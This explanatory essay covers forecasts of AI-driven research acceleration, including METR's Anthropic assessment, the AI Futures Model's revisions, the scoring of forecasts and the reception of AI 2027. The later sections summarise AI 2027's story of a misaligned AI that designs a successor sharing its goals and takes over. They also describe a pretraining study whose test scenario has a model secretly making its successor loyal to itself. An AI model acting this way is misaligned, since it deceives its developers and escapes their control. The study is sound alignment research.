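*AI research acceleration* is the speed-up that comes from AI doing part of AI research. It is a deployment effect, so in principle a forecaster can build it into a model. But the forecaster has to estimate how large the effect is and how fast it is growing, and nobody can observe how AI research would have gone over the same months without AI.

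### Why a trend line fails

A trend line projects past growth into the future, which works if the causes of growth stay much the same. When AI does part of the research, the pace of progress depends on how capable AI already is. Each advance brings the next one sooner, so progress rises above the trend line.

Suppose a milestone is three years away at the old pace. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and the pace then holds steady, the milestone is 3 ÷ 1.7, or about 1.8 years, away. If the pace starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, then the progress made after T years, counted in years at the old pace, is

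1.7 × (2^T − 1) ÷ 0.693,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. This reaches three when T is about 1.15. The table adds two other cases and a more distant milestone.

| Pace from now on (old pace = 1) | Years to a milestone 3 years away at the old pace | Years to a milestone 10 years away at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 for one year, then back to 1 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| 1.7 throughout | 1.8 | 5.9 |
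| 1.7, doubling every two years | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1.7, doubling every year | 1.15 | 2.3 |

The pace today is 1.7 in all four cases, so even a perfect measurement of it would leave the more distant milestone anywhere from about two to nine years away.

A trend can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automation. One widely used trend is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, found that it doubled about every 3.5 months among more recent models, or grew roughly tenfold each year.

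Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that time horizons had grown 40% faster since October 2024, and that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had grown 90% faster since April 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

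### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

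The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

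The estimate of 1.9 depends on which models METR counts and how it fits the trend. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. It also suggested that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is probably too low.

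The choice of index matters too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the higher end. Todd considers coding the better guide to whether AI is speeding up AI research. But a company will probably improve fastest at the skills it works on most.

Unreleased models also affected the estimate, raising it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The data from public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its most powerful model family, with no lasting change of pace. The online commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well. A forecaster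 who treats the jump as part of the trend will expect similar gains each year.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, though it thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

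Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the cuts and whether its own findings depended on the removed evidence. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

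### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling research speed

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two.

AI progress comes from larger training runs and better software (algorithms and model designs). Suppose each normally contributes half. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

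Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which research output is proportional to the square root of labour times experimental compute. With the same compute, doubling output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Suppose doubling the efficiency of AI software takes as much research as everyone has done so far, and research effort doubles each year. Total research then goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 over three years, and efficiency doubles once a year. If AI makes everyone twice as productive from now on, total research goes from 1 to 3, 7 and 15, and efficiency doubles 1.58 times in the first year, 1.22 times in the second and 1.10 times in the third. A one-off gain in productivity therefore speeds up progress only temporarily,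 and keeping progress at twice its old pace requires AI's contribution to keep growing.

Allowing for this, Cotra suggests that researchers may now need to be about ten times as fast, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff gave about 12 times. Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up as each researcher getting ten days, for meetings and reading as well as coding, for every day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this *serial labour acceleration*. A tenfold speed-up of this kind is worth much more than hiring ten times as many people, because they would have to coordinate.

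### How the AI Futures Model treats automation

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calculates this feedback instead of extrapolating a trend. It forecasts three main milestones on the way to superintelligence. An *Automated Coder* could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* could do all of its AI research. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

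At each step, the model calculates how much research gets done from human and AI coding work, experimental compute, and *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. This research improves software. Better software and more training compute produce more capable AI, which contributes more coding and better taste to the next step.

The loop slows as new ideas become harder to find, and faster coding helps less once researchers are waiting for computers to run their experiments. The project runs the model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities to get a range of dates. It acknowledges that many of its estimates of these quantities are intuitive guesses.

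The model that accompanied *AI 2027* was cruder. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast for ever. It also ignored experimental compute and had a bug that exaggerated the help researchers got from early AI systems. Fixing such problems and updating other estimates moved the typical date for automated coding about five years later. About two of those years came from lowering the modelled effect of AI on research before coding was fully automated.

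### Four forecasts in eleven months

The project has published dated forecasts, so anyone can follow them. The table gives each forecaster's median date for the arrival of an Automated Coder.

| Forecast published | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

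In December, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two, but they continued at the faster rate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. After seeing how well Anthropic's Opus 4.6 performed, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. If the horizon simply doubles every four months, this change alone brings the milestone about six months closer.

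A weakness of forecasting from time horizons is that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to automated coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simple version, the gain, meaning the uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028.

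The starting value was a guess between very different measurements. METR's trial had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and Anthropic's staff survey had found 4. METR's figure was probably too low because developers kept tasks out of the trial. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027.

The forecasters found it encouraging that methods based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates. However, they concede in a note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their estimates. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the same people guess the inputs to all of them.

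In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures implied AI's contribution alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. This matches crediting AI with 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9 times that rate. In August, even the most aggressive of their forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of reaching at least 1.7 by November at under 4%.

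All the forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone comes after the Automated Coder, which Lifland had not expected until 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

The forecasters had no firm explanation for the miss. The December revision probably contributed, because it sharply reduced the help that researchers were predicted to get from AI before full automation, and METR's figures suggest that this help was much larger than predicted. By those figures, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whose model the project had set aside as too aggressive. The older model could still be wrong, since its mistakes may have happened to offset something else it left out.

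Other forecasters also expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose work on labour acceleration several of these calculations use, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

### Keeping only the runs that match

To update the model quickly, Lifland and colleagues kept its structure and ranges of guesses but discarded every run that did not match METR's figure. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The dates moved later when they also required AI to have sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026.

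This kind of filtering keeps the feedback in the forecast, so the model can still be used to predict what happens after the first milestones, unlike a straight line fitted to the last year's progress. The surviving runs also have implications that people can test. In the typical run, AI systems already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If tests showed that they did not, the model would have matched METR's figure for the wrong reason.

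The main risk is that filtering treats an uncertain estimate as certain. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance to a pace of at least 1.7, and a result like METR's is four times as likely if the pace is that high as if it is lower. The result raises the odds from 4:96 to 16:96, a probability of about 14%, but filtering sets the probability to 100%. Raising it to even 50% would take a result 24 times as likely at that pace as at a lower one.

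Lifland and colleagues could fairly answer that they never fully trusted the model that produced the 4%, so the low probability is partly evidence that the model was wrong. But that also gives them reason to doubt the surviving runs, which come from the same model. Only a small fraction of runs survive, those in which several guesses happened to be extreme together. If something outside the model caused the acceleration, filtering will still attribute it to causes in the model and project those forward.

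Simpler methods, used to check the February 2027 result, gave later dates, but not by much. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of labour uplift gave mid-2028. These estimates aren't fully independent, because several rely on data from Anthropic.

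### What else could explain the speed-up

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later reconsidered. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute but not in *experimental* compute, which researchers use to test ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even without extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably increased its experimental compute, since more productive researchers can make better use of more experiments. On this view, experimental compute and AI labour contributed about equally.

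If the company bought more experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, whether to credit AI is partly a matter of definition. What happens next matters more for a forecast. A company can raise experimental compute above trend only as long as it can find the chips and money, whereas a gain from automation may lead to further gains. Two forecasters could agree that the pace is 1.7 today and still expect different rows of the table of paces above, one in which the pace falls back and one in which it keeps doubling.

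Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up researchers as much as METR's figures seem to imply. If the serial speed-up were sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than the best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli converts these answers into a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would raise the overall pace by only 10 to 12%.

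That survey is weaker evidence than it looks. It covered a different company, and its respondents compared the newest AI with the older GPT-5.2, so the result excludes any gain from GPT-5.2 itself. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher than 1.3 but thinks it is far below seven. Reports of a twelvefold gain may partly reflect the wording of the polls, since staff who say they are 12 times as productive might not agree that they are 1,100% more productive, which is the same gain.

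Google DeepMind's recent models caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's on public benchmarks, although its published figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If automated research were now the main source of progress, a company with less of it should have fallen behind. Tadepalli acknowledges that Google may still trail on unreleased models.

Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR measured progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, which is weak evidence about whether a system that is superhuman at AI research would soon be superhuman at everything else. Such a system might first need data from other fields that take time to collect. Someone who already believed in this limit has no reason to change their mind because of METR's result. The AI Futures Project itself described its step from research ability to general ability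 as very rough, and the 35 to 65% forecast depends on that step.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the two, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as the expected case. A small difference in how fast progress accelerates can shift the dates greatly, as the ten-year column of the table shows.

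### Scoring a forecast before its milestone arrives

Nobody can score a forecast of superhuman research until it happens or the date passes, but forecasters can score the intermediate quantities it depends on, such as the pace of progress in November 2026. If METR's figure is right, a forecast of 4% for a pace of at least 1.7 gets a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible. If the true pace was below 1.7, the score is 0.002. An evaluator who thinks METR's figure has a 60% chance of being right would expect a score of about 0.55. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by agreeing beforehand whose measurement will count, but they will then be predicting that measurement, including any errors.

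The AI 2027 project's own scoring shows that the choice of quantities matters. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and, by averaging categories of predictions, found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%. By August, the project's estimate was 70 to 90%.

A critic on the site Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that company revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The 17% was uncertain, because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the scenario's start. The average can't settle the disagreement, and a good average can hide a large error in the research speed-up.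 A forecast that rests on that speed-up should therefore get a separate score for it.

*Dated versions* matter because a forecaster who keeps revising will always end up close to the truth. Suppose, for illustration, that an Automated Coder arrives in January 2028. Kokotajlo's median would have been about two years late in December 2025, half a year late in April and two months early in August. Lifland's would have been at least four years late, then two and a half, then two. Scoring each version for the months it stood gives credit for being right early. Many other forecasters would also score poorly this way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had been among those expecting the slowest progress, while company leaders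 had been slightly too optimistic.

Both the median and the range of a forecast should be scored. In August, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for an Automated Coder were January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. Under the interval score that the Covid-19 evaluators used, Kokotajlo would score better than Lifland unless the milestone came after about April 2034, because Lifland's range is 40 years wider. But that score can't be calculated until the milestone arrives. If forecasters also give the probability that it will arrive by fixed dates, such as the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, they can be scored on each date even if it never arrives.

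Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that a reliable trend in coding uplift would be a reason to rebuild the model around it, and that revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would point to earlier dates. The August revision gave uplift the most weight, so readers can tell that this change followed a stated plan.

Finally, the *condition* on a forecast has to be clear. Until August, the project had not settled whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if development went as fast as technology allowed. Its documentation implied the first, but some forecasters assumed the second. If governments had slowed development that summer, nobody could have said whether the December and April forecasts were wrong. The August forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible, and the November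 ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. These conditions differ slightly, and neither includes a threshold for how large a delay would count.

The condition matters more because the forecasters want to make it false. Lifland and colleagues used the November update to call for an industry-wide pause, and if companies or governments follow that advice, the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 can't be tested. Forecasts of the earlier intermediate quantities could still be scored, since their dates had already passed.

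The project could also publish a second forecast that assumes a specified slowdown. Since August its model has simulated the training of each leading AI system, so it can estimate the effect of policies that reduce computing power. If such a policy took effect, the forecasters could rerun the August version with the actual amount of computing power and see how far off its other assumptions were, much as epidemiologists rerun a model with the actual vaccination rate.

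## A published scenario and its readers

Mostly specialists followed the AI Futures Project's revisions to its dates, but the scenario that made the project famous reached a much wider audience, including the Vice President of the United States. The scenario is partly about how officials and AI companies respond to advanced AI, and some of those officials and people at those companies have read it, so it could influence the events it describes.

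### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Through 2025 and 2026 its AI agents get better at coding and start to speed up its research. In early 2027 China steals its leading model, which tightens the race between the two countries. Within about a year, OpenBrain's systems go from automating coding to *superintelligence*, meaning they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the newest system is *misaligned*, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. An employee leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

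In the race ending, the company keeps using the misaligned system, which designs a successor that shares its goals. People hand over more and more of the economy and government to AI, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company spends a few months switching to safer methods, and its next systems are aligned.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added a more hopeful slowdown ending that branches from roughly the same starting point. Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they wanted to work out what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem too certain. They also tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. Lifland agrees that humanity is luckier in the slowdown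 ending than it should expect to be.

### A best guess, but not advice

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aim to predict accurately. In a footnote they add that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping that this will help the prediction come true. They deny doing this and hope that what they describe never happens.

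The year in the title is easy to misread because 2027 was the team's most likely single year for human-level AI at publication, while their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 30% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and all later years 45%. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster gives a 70% chance to other years, and the median falls in 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

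In a story built from the most likely events, AI will usually advance faster than the story's authors expect. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a blog post from the weeks after publication, gives the example of a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. Each is more likely not to happen, so none appears in the story. But if the three are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens, and any of them could delay AI.

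Kokotajlo didn't always make the distinction clear. In an interview in the week of publication, quoted in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he predicted that AI would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms expected a backlash from people who misunderstood the forecast, and wished the authors had predicted it more visibly. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about the medians to the scenario's front page.

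### Would it speed up the race or slow it down?

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, approves of the authors' wish to shake people out of passivity, but thinks they are probably speeding up the race they want to slow. He argues that the scenario could give free marketing, from apparently independent experts, to companies that want investors to believe powerful AI is imminent. Its plot about conflict between the United States and China could also feed the fears of hawks in both countries, who then give AI companies more money and power.

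Saffron Huang, who works on the societal effects of AI, makes a related criticism in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang thinks that a smooth story by forecasters with impressive credentials makes the future seem inevitable, when it should help readers see where they could change it. A friend who works in AI safety told Huang that the scenario was discouraging. If people who might have slowed the race give up, the forecast could help to fulfil itself even if it persuades no investors.

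In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo worries that companies will use *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors and cite China as a reason to cut corners on safety. But he thinks the scenario makes little difference to what they do, because they would find another justification without it. He compares staying silent to refusing to mention a cliff in case the bus driver accelerates. He hopes that people who see the danger will steer away from it, which would make the forecast self-defeating.

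Both effects could happen at once. The disagreement is about which is larger, and that depends on what investors and officials would have done without the scenario. Investors were already offering AI companies plenty of money. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had never made a product, was valued at $30 billion, according to the project's blog post. That supports Kokotajlo's view that the scenario added little to fundraising. But if companies and governments were already so committed to racing, one more warning may not have slowed them much either.

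### Was it read, or did it change a decision?

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched one long interview about the scenario. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI and appeared on podcasts ranging from the New York Times's *Hard Fork* to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. Rodriguez and Cox, writing about a later podcast episode, put the scenario's readership in the millions.

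The best-known reader is Vice President JD Vance, who told the podcast host Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. Some people concluded that the scenario had strengthened his belief in a race, and others that it had led him to consider a pause. His answer can't settle this, because nobody knows what he would have said if he hadn't read it, and American officials had already seen China as a technological rival for years.

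Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* also reports that Vance read the scenario and that it drew attention from AI researchers and the media, but does not link any government decision to it. Neither Marcus nor Kokotajlo cites an actual pitch to investors that used it. In MacKenzie's terms, this is generic performativity, with no evidence yet that using the forecast made a difference.

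The evidence about influence is better for Imperial College's Covid-19 report, because the British government's advisers left a record of what they recommended before and after it. Similar evidence for *AI 2027* would be an official's memo or a company's plan that cited the scenario and differed from an earlier version.

The clearest effects so far are on other people who write scenarios. The European think tank CFG consulted the project informally while developing its own scenario. One reader wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay rapid AI progress into the next decade. The project also ran a scenario contest that drew about 15 entries. Kokotajlo thought most of them were poor.

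### When the forecasters recommend a slowdown

In July 2026 the project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, but the two governments delay it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries agree to send all new AI chips to data centres that each side can inspect, and to find existing chips and move them there too. The project estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both sides then raise the permitted level of AI ability together, and in the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as top human experts.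 For the rest of the decade, those systems help work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The project doesn't recommend waiting much longer, because treaties break down and technology makes secret projects easier. It calculates that a country hiding the other 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

*AI 2040* is both a recommendation and a conditional forecast. It assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and sometimes try to thwart the plan. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. Alexander adds the economist Milton Friedman's argument that political change comes in crises and favours whoever has a plan ready.

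If the two governments followed the advice, superintelligence would not arrive when the project had forecast. To see how to score such a forecast fairly, suppose a forecaster gives a deal a 20% chance, and gives superintelligence by the end of 2030 a 60% chance without a deal and a 10% chance with one. The forecaster's overall chance of superintelligence by then is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. The table shows the Brier scores if the countries sign the deal, keep to it, and reach the end of 2030 without superintelligence.

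| Forecast | Probability given | What happened | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by end of 2030 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| The same, if there is a deal | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| The same, if there is no deal | 60% | Condition not met | None |
| A deal | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |

A fair scorer should say that the forecaster was right to expect a long delay under a deal but badly underestimated the chance of one. The 60% forecast is untested. The forecaster can't claim it as a success by arguing that the warning worked, because a forecaster who had said 95% could make the same argument.

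*AI 2027* included a political forecast of this kind. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the scenario assumes basically no meaningful regulation of AI. A verified international deal would prove that assumption wrong.

Forecasters whose dates pass without incident may also claim that people heeded them. A scorer should accept this only if somebody took a specific action, before the date, that was large enough to explain the delay. A treaty covering nearly all AI chips would qualify, but a summit declaration with no binding limits would not. One reader of the plan argued that even under a treaty, researchers could discover and publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. If that happened, the forecast of a long delay would be wrong.

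### Grading the claims one by one

In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. He goes through its claims in an Asterisk interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Nardo (2026) draws on that interview in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and finds that the technical claims in both scenarios mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

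The table gives some of the claims. Training runs are measured in the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Claim | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots write out notes to themselves before answering | 2021 essay | Happened |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2021 essay | About right |
| AI causes a big surge in propaganda | 2021 essay | Smaller than he feared |
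| The internet splits into separate ideological systems | 2021 essay | Did not happen |
| China centralises its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026 | *AI 2027* | Did not happen |

Nardo's explanation is that forecasters could predict technical progress by extending steady trends, but politics has no such trends. Nobody can extend a trend to learn whether the United States and China will negotiate. The team's methods for political events were less formal. In an early draft of *AI 2027*, SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, became law, and the team had to change the draft when that didn't happen. To choose a winner for the 2028 presidential election, they asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and went with Vance as the best guess.

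Nardo's sample is small, and the claims were selected and sorted after the events. There are also exceptions. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that the 2021 essay's political claims included a correct prediction of sweeping controls on AI chip exports. Political forecasts can also be precise. The team predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, and defended the figure by noting that climate change had recently scored 1%.

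Nardo also points out that the project's model doesn't calculate the political response, which the forecasters set by hand as an assumption. That is legitimate in a conditional forecast, as it was in the Covid-19 projections. But the political response is one of the main ways publishing the forecast could change the outcome, so the model can't show whether the forecast would still be correct after governments had read it.

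Graders can score the same claims differently. In autumn 2025 the online post *Checking in on AI-2027* judged that the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 had largely come true and that progress was about one month behind. Losing one month in the six since publication means progress at about 83% of the scenario's pace, well above the 65% that Lifland and Kokotajlo gave for the whole of 2025.

Judgments of a forecast also depend on how strictly each claim is graded. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, up from 38%. By early August the best score was about 60%. The prediction failed as a yes-or-no claim, but the best score had risen by about 22 of the predicted 27 points, or about 81%.

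### Whole stories and separate claims

Marcus judges the story as a whole. He argues that if it depends on eight independent steps, each with a 5% chance, the chance that all eight happen is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. Kokotajlo accepts that this exact scenario is extremely unlikely. But that is true of any detailed story, including an accurate account of last year written the year before.

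The steps aren't independent either. If five independent claims each have a 60% chance, all five come true about 8% of the time. But suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each claim has a 95% chance if it is fast and a 25% chance if it is slow. Each claim still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all five come true is about 39%. This also makes a long list of successes less impressive, because five correct claims may be little more than one correct guess about the pace of progress.

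Scoring separate claims has its own problems. Huang finds it hard to tell which details in *AI 2027* its authors stand behind. Jessica Dai, who discusses the scenario with Huang, expects that if a specific event didn't happen, defenders would say the general trend still held. Dai also notes that someone who makes many predictions will get some right by chance. A scorer can deal with these problems if the authors list their claims in advance, with a probability for each, and other forecasters answer the same questions. *AI 2027* has a side panel of numerical forecasts, but much of the plot has no probabilities.

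Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest, reports on a survey that asked many people a set of separate questions about AI in 2025. This lets readers compare forecasters on equal terms. But separate questions don't show how one event leads to another, which is the main thing a scenario adds.

Some of a scenario's value also can't be scored. While preparing *AI 2027*, the team ran war games, and in one, players used advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors. Presidents could then check whether the other side was keeping a treaty. The American president also used the detectors to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team had not thought of this before.

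The project has taken bets on both kinds of claim. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the scenario's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 the whole of *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*. The project wins $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate and loses $100 if it doesn't, so the project expects to profit if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 11%. The judges can compare the two scenarios without giving either a probability, but they still have to decide what counts as accurate. The possible judges include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AI systems at the time.

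### Readers that are machines

AI systems also learn from text about AI. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of writing, a stage called *pretraining*, and that writing may include forecasts in which AI systems deceive people and seize power. If a model learns from these forecasts that AI systems behave this way, it might do the same when told that it is an AI system. The forecasts would then help bring about what they predict without persuading any human.

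Kokotajlo worries less about AI systems learning from *AI 2027* than about investors reading it. He told jasmi.news that companies should remove the scenario from their training data, but that nobody should trust an AI system that would take over because it had read a story. A company careless enough to trust such a system would probably fail in some other way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text has an effect. They trained versions of a small language model, with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters, and varied only the text about AI:

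- The unfiltered version learned from ordinary web text, about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).
- For the filtered version, they removed most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters.
- The third version learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AI systems choose harmful actions.
- The fourth had the same amount of extra text, but in those documents the AI systems choose well.

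They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. An AI model wrote the situations from published material on AI safety. One came from a passage in *AI 2027* about an AI system designing its successor. The model being tested had to choose between making the successor loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to its own.

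Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect spread to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
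| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker than the evidence that good ones help. Extra stories of misaligned AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the matching questions and not at all on the others. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between two options. The filtered model did better than the unfiltered one on both sets of questions, but the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from forecasts.

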